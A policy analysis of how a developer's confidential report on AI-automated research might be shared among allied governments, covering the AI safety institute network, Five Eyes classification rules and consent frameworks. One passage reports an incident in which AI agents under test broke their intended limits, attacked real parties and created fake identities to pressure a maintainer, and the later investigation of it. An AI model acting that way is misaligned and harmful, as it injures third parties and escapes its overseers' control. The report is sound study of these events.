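Before the San Francisco meeting, three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested how the network should choose its work. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommended topics that are urgent and important for safety, that suit the institutes' skills, and on which members can achieve more together than separately. One example was standards, where the researchers particularly wanted members to work towards agreement on safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks.

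The language exercise fits these criteria well, especially the third. The July guidance fits them less well. It is a kind of agreed standard and should make results from different countries easier to compare, but it covers how to run a test, not what a company should do about the result. Work on safety frameworks would have brought the institutes closer to Calder's case. For example, they might have had to agree on what a developer should do, and whom it should tell, once its models carry out most of its research.

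CSIS, also writing before the meeting, took the network's purpose from the Seoul Statement, which aimed to accelerate the science of AI safety worldwide. The network has done reasonably well by that standard. Most of what it has published would fall in Thurnherr's lowest tier, the information that institutes can share by default.

### Why confidential reports go elsewhere

UK AISI shares sensitive information with other institutes. Lord Wood told the House of Lords that the institute works closely with its counterparts to share the latest information on frontier models' capabilities and risks, especially where national security is concerned. He mentioned the network separately, so this sharing may well take place between pairs of institutes rather than through the network.

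When Britain and Canada, both members of the network, renewed their AI partnership in October 2026, they named Five Eyes rather than the network as a channel for sensitive reports. They promised to improve information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Five Eyes is an older intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Six of the network's ten members are outside it.

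One good reason for this choice is that the institutes have very unequal access to developers. CAISI and UK AISI have tested unreleased American models under arrangements with the companies, and those arrangements rest on trust that took time to build. If CAISI passed a report to the whole network, it would risk its relationship with Calder for the benefit of members that have no such relationship to lose, and it would probably get little in return.

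Some members also have AI companies that compete with American ones, including Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. Calder's annex on its training method could save either company a great deal of work. Even if nobody stole the annex, an official who had read it might later advise on national AI policy or take a job in the industry, and would probably remember what it said. Calder would have the same concern about UK AISI, since Britain also has AI companies, but it can negotiate terms with one institute much more easily than with nine. A report shared with more institutes could also leak from more places.

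The members do not appear to have published common rules on secrecy. The Seoul signatories mentioned only promoting "appropriate research security practices". An institute that received Calder's report through the network would have to apply its own country's rules on who may read it, how to store it and whether the public can request a copy. Calder would therefore need advice on ten legal systems to know what it was agreeing to.

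The members' legal powers differ too. UK AISI is a research organisation and cannot compel a developer to do anything. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which NAAIMES cite in their guidance, already requires developers' evaluations to meet standards of validity and reproducibility. A candid report that Calder wrote for UK AISI could therefore prompt questions from the Commission, so Calder's lawyers would probably make it less candid.

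These problems are reasons not to send a whole report to every member. Two members could still share one privately, and people who have met through the network may find this easier to arrange. The network's work on methods could also help the recipient judge the report.

### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

By September 2026, several governments wanted closer cooperation than the network provided. On 18 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of like-minded ministers to strengthen international cooperation on AI safety. The UK government mentions the meeting in one sentence, without naming the participants or any decision, so there is no public basis for thinking that they agreed to exchange developers' information. Four days later, Solomon talked with G7 counterparts about creating an international organisation for AI safety, according to *Minister says he's working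 with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026). This suggests that Canada, at least, did not think the existing network was enough.

In between, on 21 September, leaders issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and lists the first signatories, who represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring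 states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The second request comes closest to covering development reports, but it creates no channel for sharing them. The leaders did not say who should report to whom, which incidents count as serious, or how governments should protect the information they receive. The request also covers only incidents, and Calder has not had one. The proposed institution might eventually be more relevant, because automated AI research is an obvious candidate for a capability threshold, but someone would still have to tell the institution that a company had crossed that threshold.

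Neither the United States nor Britain was among the first signatories. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that the American government was then rejecting any push to regulate the technology. An appeal for shared reporting does little to get information from American companies if their government has not joined it.

Two days after the call, speakers at a high-level UN Security Council meeting on AI made related proposals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share emerging vulnerabilities and threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A leading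 developer's support for such channels is encouraging, but Altman was talking about threats that others need to defend against. A company may feel differently about sharing the state of its own research.

Nine governments and nine companies went somewhat further in an agreement they made in Paris on 9 November, which is set out in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

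| Statement | Current network members that signed | Closest provision to development reports | Channel created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Statement, May 2024 | All except Kenya | Information about models, "as appropriate" | None directly, but it led to the network |
| Call for Control, September 2026 (first signatories) | Australia, Canada, European Commission, Kenya, Singapore | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | None; asks states to explore a new institution |
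| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Canada, France, Japan, United Kingdom | Timely information on serious incidents and warning signs | None; suggests exploring a mechanism |

In Paris, the signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The last phrase might cover Calder's report. If models that do most of a company's research could soon produce much more dangerous models, an official could reasonably call this a precursor signal. But the declaration doesn't define the term, so a company could just as reasonably disagree. The signatories saw value only in exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

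They gave the network the more modest role of making evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, but there is no equivalent arrangement for sensitive findings.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the declaration, but Google, Meta and the US government did not. The passage on sharing covers exchanges between governments and between companies and governments, and it does not limit a company to sharing with its home government. If a company like Calder had signed, UK AISI could cite this passage when asking it directly for the report, though the company could still refuse.

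## Five Eyes intelligence and cyber security channels

The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have exchanged secrets since the 1940s, so, unlike the network of AI institutes, they already have common rules on who may read a document, how to store it and whom the reader may tell. But they wrote these rules mainly for intercepted messages, and the rules do not easily fit a company's account of its own research.

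In December 2026, Britain's cyber agency confirmed that an American partner had told it about a discovery AI companies had reported to the US government. This is probably the clearest public case so far of findings reaching an ally through the developer's home government. Because it involved sharing information rather than access to a model, it is better evidence about Calder's report than the joint tests of 2024.

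### The UKUSA agreement

The alliance grew out of the British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement, which the two countries' signals intelligence boards signed on 5 March 1946. The agreement, later known as UKUSA, stayed secret until 2010, when the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, released the text.

The agreement covers work on foreign communications, such as intercepting messages, obtaining codebooks and equipment, breaking ciphers and translating the results. Each side shares the products of this work by default and may withhold one only if the other agrees. The rule for methods and techniques is looser. Either side may withhold these when its "special interests" require it, provided it notifies the other. Both sides said they would keep exceptions to a minimum.

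On paper, the British were entitled to more in 1946 than UK AISI is today. An American agency could keep a codebreaking technique from the British, but it was supposed to tell them that it was withholding something. The published terms of the 2024 memorandum between the two countries' AI institutes include no such rule.

Neither side could deal with a third country on communications intelligence unless the other agreed. Canada, Australia and New Zealand were not parties in 1946, but the drafters did not treat them as third countries, and a revision in the 1950s lists them as collaborating Commonwealth countries. Each government also needed the other's consent, case by case, before passing intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially.

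Calder's report almost certainly falls outside the default, because it is an American company's description of its own work and was not intercepted from a foreign government. Sharing it would therefore be US officials' choice, and the agreement would give Britain no claim to it. A weakness in a widely used cipher is a closer fit, because it can help an agency read foreign messages. It would then look like a method, which the NSA could withhold after giving notice. However, these texts are at least about seventy years old, and the five governments keep their current arrangements secret.

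### How a company's report could enter the channel

An agency with access to the channel has to receive the report first. CAISI is part of a civilian standards body, so it would probably have to hand Calder's report to the NSA or another agency that works with foreign intelligence partners. The handover takes time, and Calder may not have agreed to it. Calder could avoid the delay by briefing the NSA directly. At this point the report is still complete, and only the officials handling it have read it.

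The agency then decides whether to classify it. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, the agency can do so only if the government owns, produces or controls the information, the information falls into a listed category, such as scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and an official can describe the damage that a leak could do. Calder's report probably fits the scientific and technological category, but it is less clear that the government controls a document that Calder wrote and still has on its own servers. The agency may find it simpler to write a summary and classify that.

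Classifying a report limits its readers to people with a security clearance and a need to know, though it doesn't by itself remove any detail. It also moves the text onto separate computer systems that most civil servants don't have at their desks. If the content is harmless enough, agencies can leave it unclassified and share it faster.

An ally cannot automatically read a classified American document, even if its officials have the right clearances. The main rule for intelligence is Intelligence Community Directive 403, which lets agencies share with foreign governments only when sharing is consistent with US security and foreign policy and the agencies can expect an identifiable benefit to the United States. Designated disclosure officers apply the rule. They can disclose information, which under the directive means letting a foreign official see or hear it without keeping a copy, or release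 it, which means handing over a copy. For example, a British analyst might hear a briefing on Calder's fifteen pages but not receive a copy.

This decision can be quick for routine intelligence, because officers have precedents and standing permissions. Calder's report would be a new kind of document, so it could well wait longer here than anywhere else. A senior official would have to decide what the United States gains by letting Britain know how far ahead an American company is.

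If American officials decide that a document can be shared, they mark it with the countries allowed to receive it. "REL TO USA, GBR" permits release to Britain alone, while "REL TO USA, FVEY" permits release to all five members. "NOFORN" rules out foreign readers. Adding a marking takes seconds, but changing it can be slow because a recipient who later wants to include Canada has to ask the Americans.

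Officials would also remove details about the company, probably before they settled the final marking. They might drop Calder's annex and call the company "a US AI developer". US intelligence rules count most American companies as "US persons", and agencies routinely mask the names of US persons in reports based on intercepts. They may do the same here out of habit or to reassure Calder. Masking the name would protect Calder less than it would an ordinary business, because a reader could guess it from a very short list.

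Agencies can also write a tearline, a less sensitive version of the findings that recipients may pass to more people. For Calder's report, this might be the one-sentence finding without the evidence that UK AISI's analysts would most want to check. Each cut makes the report easier to share but leaves recipients less able to judge it, and the editing takes time.

Finally, the agency sends what remains over a secure network, in this example under originator control (marked ORCON in the American system). If the NSA wrote the summary, the NSA is the originator, and Calder has no say unless it negotiated one earlier. The first reader can receive the summary almost instantly, but sharing it further can be slow, because the British recipient might have to ask Washington before showing it even to UK AISI.

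An urgent warning could clear these steps in a day if senior officials wanted it to, but a fifteen-page report on research automation could take weeks because no single day's delay would seem to matter.

### The joint warning and the partnership with Canada

The five countries' cyber security agencies already speak publicly about frontier AI. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 the agencies' leaders told businesses that frontier AI would "fundamentally" change both attack and defence within months. They recommended exposing fewer systems, repairing flaws faster, dealing with outdated equipment, tightening control over who can log in, and rehearsing for a breach. According to *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* (Stanciuc, 2026), they also warned that models capable of serious cyber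 harm were months from public availability.

The agencies expected these models to exceed the industry's own expectations. Some of them may therefore have seen private evidence, perhaps from developers, though they cited none. By then the trade press was writing about the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, so the agencies could have reached the same view from public sources. The warning is good evidence that five governments can agree quickly on advice about AI, but only weak evidence that they were exchanging companies' confidential reports.

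The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed on 13 October 2026 is more direct. The UK government says the two countries will develop compatible AI security standards, improve how they share information, and expand technical cooperation through regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Only the passage on sharing information mentions "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".

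The governments seem to have intended their AI institutes to discuss methods and risks in the ordinary way, and sensitive reports to go through the intelligence system. That division is sensible, but they did not define "sensitive reporting". The phrase could cover a developer's report to UK AISI, or only intelligence about foreign hackers. The word "appropriate" also leaves officials free to decide that no channel is suitable for a particular document.

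Neither Britain nor Canada is home to most of the leading developers, so much of what they could tell each other would come from American companies or the US government. If the NSA gave Britain Calder's findings with permission to share them only within Britain, the new partnership would not entitle Britain to pass them to Canada. Britain could more freely share what UK AISI had learned directly from Calder, subject to any promises it had made to the company.

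### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that researchers at each company, working independently, had recently discovered flaws in cryptography on which internet security depends. Both teams were testing unreleased models at the time. The flaws are mathematical, so repairing one product would not remove them. They do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

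The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so it is impossible to say how long the information took to reach Washington, or how long Washington kept it before telling anyone else.

The US government first referred publicly to the discoveries on Wednesday, 2 December. The NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said jointly that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds* that the NSA told these operators to remove several encryption methods but did not say that anyone had broken them.

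The warning was also confusing because the American agencies did not make clear whether it was about research that Anthropic had published two days earlier, on 30 November. That research described a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them.

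On the day of the American advisory, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, told organisations to act urgently but in line with its existing timetable. On Thursday, 3 December, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms currently in use, and was separate from Anthropic's published work. The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

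The private briefing let Britain clear up the confusion with Anthropic's lattice research two days before the companies did so themselves, and tell the public with some authority not to worry about their bank accounts. The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse used the discovery to insist that its deadlines "aren't optional".

Martin's report does not mention Five Eyes. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA, which suggests that the NSA was the partner, but the two agencies could have spoken through a bilateral channel. It is also unclear when the briefing took place and whether Britain received the companies' own reports, a full technical account or a short summary. The NCSC called the discovery valid, so it must have either checked the mathematics or trusted the Americans' judgement, but Whitehouse did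 not say which.

It is also not public whether Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to the briefing. Their consultation with the government on "what to disclose and when" may have covered allies, or only the public announcement. The case therefore shows that a company's findings can cross the Atlantic through classified channels, but not whether this can happen without the developer's consent.

Other organisations' public positions give a rough idea of who else knew.

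| Organisation | Public position | Evidence of a private briefing |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, Britain | 3 December: the discovery is new, valid and separate from the lattice research | Yes, from its US partner |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | 5 December: AI research could affect some types of cryptography | Unclear |
| BSI, Germany's cyber security agency | 3 December: organisations should strengthen their encryption | Unclear |
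| EU governments | By 4 December: worried that Washington was not telling them everything | Their complaint suggests little or none |
| Cloudflare, a US internet company | Supported the American call to upgrade | Yes, though its head did not say by whom |

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) said there was no evidence that AI advances had broadly compromised modern encryption. It described research that "could affect" some cryptography, whereas Whitehouse had said plainly that there was a discovery. Canada may have known less than Britain, or it may have known the same and chosen more cautious words. Its membership of Five Eyes does not settle the question, since American officials can mark a document for Britain alone.

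The German call for stronger data encryption, reported in Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026), followed a similar one from the NSA. German officials could have written it after reading the public American advisory. The evidence that European officials complained about a lack of information from the US is second-hand. Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026) summarises a Politico report that EU officials were trying to assess the risk and calm the public without enough reliable information.

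It must have been galling for those officials that Cloudflare, a private company, appears to have been briefed while some allied governments were asking for a briefing. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted that "we were briefed on something" and urged people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, two of the most common kinds. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the post. Prince was giving cautious advice and not necessarily confirming which algorithms were weak, but his advice was more specific than that of Whitehouse, who declined to name any algorithms.

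Somebody had evidently decided that Cloudflare needed to know because it could help fix the problem. That is a reasonable test, and an ally could use it too. It would favour a country that runs important networks or has experts the Americans need, whether inside or outside Five Eyes.

### Where the channel works well

The December case suits an intelligence channel unusually well. An exact description of the attack might have let a hostile state reproduce it. A short summary was still useful, because the main advice was to switch to post-quantum encryption, which organisations can do without knowing the mathematics. GCHQ, which received the warning, also employs cryptographers who could understand it.

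Five Eyes agencies also have cleared staff, secure networks and decades of practice in handling each other's secrets. An American official who shares a document with GCHQ can predict fairly well how it will be handled, and GCHQ has strong reasons not to leak it because it depends on its American partners every day. An AI institute only a few years old cannot offer the same reassurance, however careful its staff are.

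Calder's report shares only some of these features. A leak could do harm, particularly if it included the annex. But an ally could not work out what to do just from a warning that AI now does most of a company's research. British officials would want to know which tasks the models perform, how people check the work and whether progress has accelerated. If the Americans sent only a summary, the British would therefore lose more than the NCSC did.

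They would also need different experts. The people in Britain best able to judge Calder's evidence probably work at UK AISI, a civilian research organisation. Some may already have high-level clearances because the institute works on national security, but others may not. New recruits can wait months for vetting, and foreign researchers may find it hard to qualify. The NCSC could receive a report that its own staff cannot fully assess and not be allowed to show it to the specialists who could.

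The Americans could reduce this problem by naming a few cleared people at UK AISI as permitted readers from the start. That would be easy to arrange before a report arrives and much harder during a crisis.

### Allies and regulators without access

The European Union, Japan and South Korea are outside Five Eyes, although all three belong to the network of AI institutes. The United States has separate agreements with each of them on protecting classified information, so it could still send them a report. However, it would have to decide on each recipient separately, and a report marked for Five Eyes would not reach them by default. Their networks are just as exposed to a dangerous model, so Five Eyes membership is a poor guide to who needs a warning.

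Classification can also keep information from regulators within a country that has received it. Suppose the NCSC learned from an American report that a new model could defeat a security system used by British banks. Financial regulators might need the information to make the banks act, but they would have to find cleared staff to read it. They would then have to justify an order to the banks without revealing the classified information behind it. Under originator control, the NCSC might also need Washington's permission before it could share the report with the regulators.

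In December the agencies avoided much of this difficulty by publishing general advice alongside their secret discussions. The NSA told operators to upgrade, the NCSC repeated its deadlines, and neither revealed what was wrong. For Calder's report they would have to invent comparable advice. A tearline that regulators could read would help if it contained enough evidence to justify action.

Giving the public too little detail also did visible harm that week. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that mixed messages left even cyber security experts struggling to judge the threat, while cryptocurrency prices plunged. The companies and the government issued coordinated statements on 5 December partly to repair this. Secrecy did not keep the public calm, but it may still have been right, since the weaknesses could help attackers.

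### What companies may fear

A developer that shares a report through an intelligence channel gives it to organisations that spy as well as defend. The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign communications, and GCHQ does the same for Britain. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also place their national cyber security centres within their signals intelligence agencies. A company that reports an encryption weakness so that people can fix it might reasonably wonder whether an agency will exploit it first.

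The US government has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials weigh whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it for intelligence and law enforcement. It is unclear whether they applied it to the December discoveries. There is no public evidence that either government has used the discoveries to read anyone's messages, and the NSA's push for rapid upgrades would tend to make them less useful for that purpose. A developer with customers in Germany or Japan would still find it awkward to explain why it had told the NSA and not them.

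Companies may also fear that a report will lead to restrictions on their models. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) says that Axios described the NSA's oversight of unreleased models as working like "a secret regulatory regime". If that is accurate, a briefing for the NSA would not be purely defensive. The agency might use what it learned about how quickly Calder's models were improving when deciding whether the company could release the next one.

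Caputo and colleagues note that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that requires companies to report security incidents. Clayton's office also sets the rules under which American agencies release intelligence to foreign governments. This could help an ally, because one official has authority over both receiving the reports and releasing intelligence abroad. It also gives a developer reason to expect that whatever it tells the task force may end up in the intelligence system, even if it addressed the report to a civilian office.

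Calder could ask for written limits before it reported anything. The limits might let the NSA use the report to protect networks and warn named allies, but not to plan intelligence operations or decide whether Calder may release a model. Officials might refuse, and Calder would struggle to detect a breach because the records would be secret. But both sides would at least know what Calder had agreed to, and a British recipient could receive the same limits with the report.

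## The developer's consent

Calder can bargain over how governments use its report because no law requires it to write one. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for frontier developers. CAISI's testing also depends on agreements that companies chose to sign.

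A developer that distrusts a recipient can usually withhold information without refusing outright. Calder could send eight pages instead of fifteen, leave out the experiments that went badly, or answer only the question officials asked, and CAISI might never notice. The consent rule therefore affects what Calder writes as well as where the document goes.

### What the published agreements contain

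The US institute signed its first agreements with developers, memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements let the institute test major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to give the companies feedback on safety "in close collaboration with" its British partner. Both companies therefore knew from the start that British staff would learn something about the American findings, but they didn't necessarily agree to let the institute share their own documents with Britain.

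Findings had already gone from an ally to the home government, the reverse of the route Calder's report would have to take. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes Anthropic as saying in June 2024 that UK AISI had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US institute under the two governments' memorandum. Anthropic announced this itself and presumably approved, but the results were UK AISI's own work.

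In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes a wide range of permitted uses, including information sharing, tests in classified settings, and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part in the tests, and an interagency task force gives regular feedback.

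A developer that signs should thus expect many American readers. Whether it should also expect British ones is less clear. The 2026 announcement does not mention the British partner, but this may mean little because press releases leave a lot out. Still, an agency that collects information partly to follow international competition has a reason not to share it with other countries.

NIST does not appear to have published the text of any of these agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agreements include a duty of confidentiality, a date for destroying documents, or a veto over foreign sharing.

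Britain has been more open. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI, has published the full text of its memoranda with three developers. The table draws on all three: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025).

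| Term | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Joint research on capabilities and security risks; data on how people use AI at work | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information | Technical exchange on capabilities, impacts and "indicators of accelerating AI progress" |
| Access to models | No specific promise | No specific promise | Priority technical access for UK AISI |
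| Permitted use | No stated limit | May include deepening knowledge "across government" | No stated limit |
| Confidentiality | No clause | No clause | Data privacy law only |
| Sharing with other countries | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Legal force | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding |
| Length | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |

Google DeepMind's memorandum comes closest to covering a report like Calder's. The share of research that a company's models do is an obvious indicator of accelerating progress, so UK AISI could reasonably ask Google DeepMind about it, but could not insist on an answer.

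All three memoranda are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, and Google DeepMind's refers to existing or future ones. This suggests that the developers may also have signed contracts with the government, such as non-disclosure agreements, and those contracts probably contain the terms Calder would care about. UK AISI has a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which provides for shared access to data and joint publications, according to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The text of that memorandum does not seem to be public either.

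A developer can describe such terms without revealing secrets. After its models broke into real systems during cyber tests, Anthropic hired METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Anthropic announced that METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, that its staff could share confidential information with METR, and that the agreement would run for eight weeks with an option to extend. Neither government has published as much about what its institute may see, though an investigation of a few incidents is easier to describe than a continuing relationship with a state.

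### Choosing a government directly

On the direct route, the developer decides which foreign governments learn about its work, and the results can be very uneven. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software first. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* counts 12 American technology companies in the inner circle and another 40 organisations, which Anthropic did not name.

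UK AISI also got early access. *That Mythos Moment*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes what the institute found. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The simulated networks were small and had nobody defending them, so the institute did not conclude that the model could break into a well-protected organisation.

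This was useful in a month when the Bank of England and the Treasury were urgently discussing the danger to banks. Unlike most of their European counterparts, British officials could judge Anthropic's claims from their own tests. Politico asked officials at eight national cyber security agencies in Europe, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in contact with Anthropic. According to heise online's *Anthropic*, the BSI had held discussions but had no access to the model. Some EU authorities had apparently received partial information. The Decoder and heise online both rely on Politico here, so they count as one piece of evidence.

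The exclusion was temporary. The European Commission pressed Anthropic for access, and a spokesperson said the Commission would make sure to get it "if needed" once the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* adds that OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to one of its models. By 1 June Anthropic was preparing to admit ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, to Project Glasswing (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The two sides still had to agree on conditions, including how far Anthropic could see into EU systems (heise online, *Anthropic opens Mythos*). On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Newman, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*,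 2026).

The threat of legal powers may have prompted Anthropic's decision, but Anthropic made it about two months before those powers began and could have been widening the programme anyway. Anthropic has not explained why Britain came first. UK AISI had tested its models for two years by then, and had helped to look for weaknesses in the safeguards of another model, Fable 5, before its launch, according to IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*. UK AISI also cannot fine anyone. A developer that chooses freely will tend to prefer a government body that it knows and that does not regulate it, and may give less weight to a country's need for the information.

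Developers do choose other partners. OpenAI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute on 29 May 2026 to exchange views on evaluation methods and cyber security, according to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026). The memorandum covers roughly what institutes already share with each other, and there is no sign that it gives Japan early access or internal reports.

A developer that shares its report with Britain may, to some extent, also be sharing it with Britain's partners. According to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters in April that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from UK AISI's work. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists "international counterparts" among those with whom officials use the institute's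 findings. Calder would want to know whether those findings could include any from its report.

All of this evidence concerns access to models. Calder could send a written report to ten governments in an afternoon, but it could not recall the copies, so it might choose the recipients even more carefully.

### What an ally learns from its own tests

A developer that lets a foreign institute test its model also lets the institute make discoveries. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes one case. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been running tests in which seven models attacked two simulated computer networks, with 122 runs in total. It had given the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure everything the models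 could do.

In ten of the runs, AI agents acted against real people and organisations. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

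UK AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs the institute had set up the task wrongly, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the intended limits. But some agents with the right instructions also broke out of those limits. The institute told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacted others affected. It then published its account so other testers could learn from it, and said it would keep investigating with both developers. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as looking forward to working with the institute on the incident.

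In October, the institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. It found that Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worse in Mythos 5. Anthropic did its own analysis, as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes.

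By then, UK AISI had also published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks of the same kind more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. It is unclear whether the institute had received the model before its release.

British officials produced these findings themselves rather than taking them from Anthropic or OpenAI documents, so Britain did not need Washington's permission to know them. It may have needed the developers' permission to publish them, depending on the terms of contracts that no outsider has seen. A confidentiality clause that applies only to "information supplied by the developer" would leave out test results. Before the first test, a lawyer for Calder would want to settle whether the contract covers them.

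Testing could even give UK AISI some of the information in Calder's report, such as how well the model designs and runs experiments, but not how much of the company's research the model does.

### Four rules for consent

Suppose CAISI holds Calder's report and UK AISI asks for it. Governments in other fields have dealt with the same problem in four ways.

| Rule | Established example | What it would mean for Calder |
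|---|---|---|
| Consent for each report | Trade secrets that companies give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | CAISI asks every time, and silence means no |
| Advance consent by category | Confidentiality waivers in merger reviews | Calder signs once, for named kinds of report and named recipients |
| Notice with a right to object | US procedure when the public requests company documents | CAISI warns Calder, hears its objections and then decides |
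| Sharing without consent | The FDA's power to share confidential data in the interest of public health | CAISI may share if the law's conditions are met |

The FDA is the most useful example because it applies different rules to different parts of one company's file. A drug maker gives the FDA test results, reports of side effects and details of how it makes the drug. Regulators in other countries often want to see this information, and the Code of Federal Regulations sets the conditions for sharing it in *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015).

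The FDA may give confidential commercial information to a foreign regulator that does a similar job, as part of joint regulatory or law enforcement work. The foreign regulator must first state in writing that it has the legal authority to keep the information from the public. It must also promise in writing not to disclose it unless the company gives written permission or the FDA confirms in writing that the information is no longer confidential. Then the FDA needs one of three grounds:

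- the company has authorised the disclosure in writing;
- disclosure would serve public health, because the foreign government would have information about a product's safety, efficacy or quality, or about an investigation;
- a foreign scientist is visiting the FDA for a joint review or long-term training, under further conditions.

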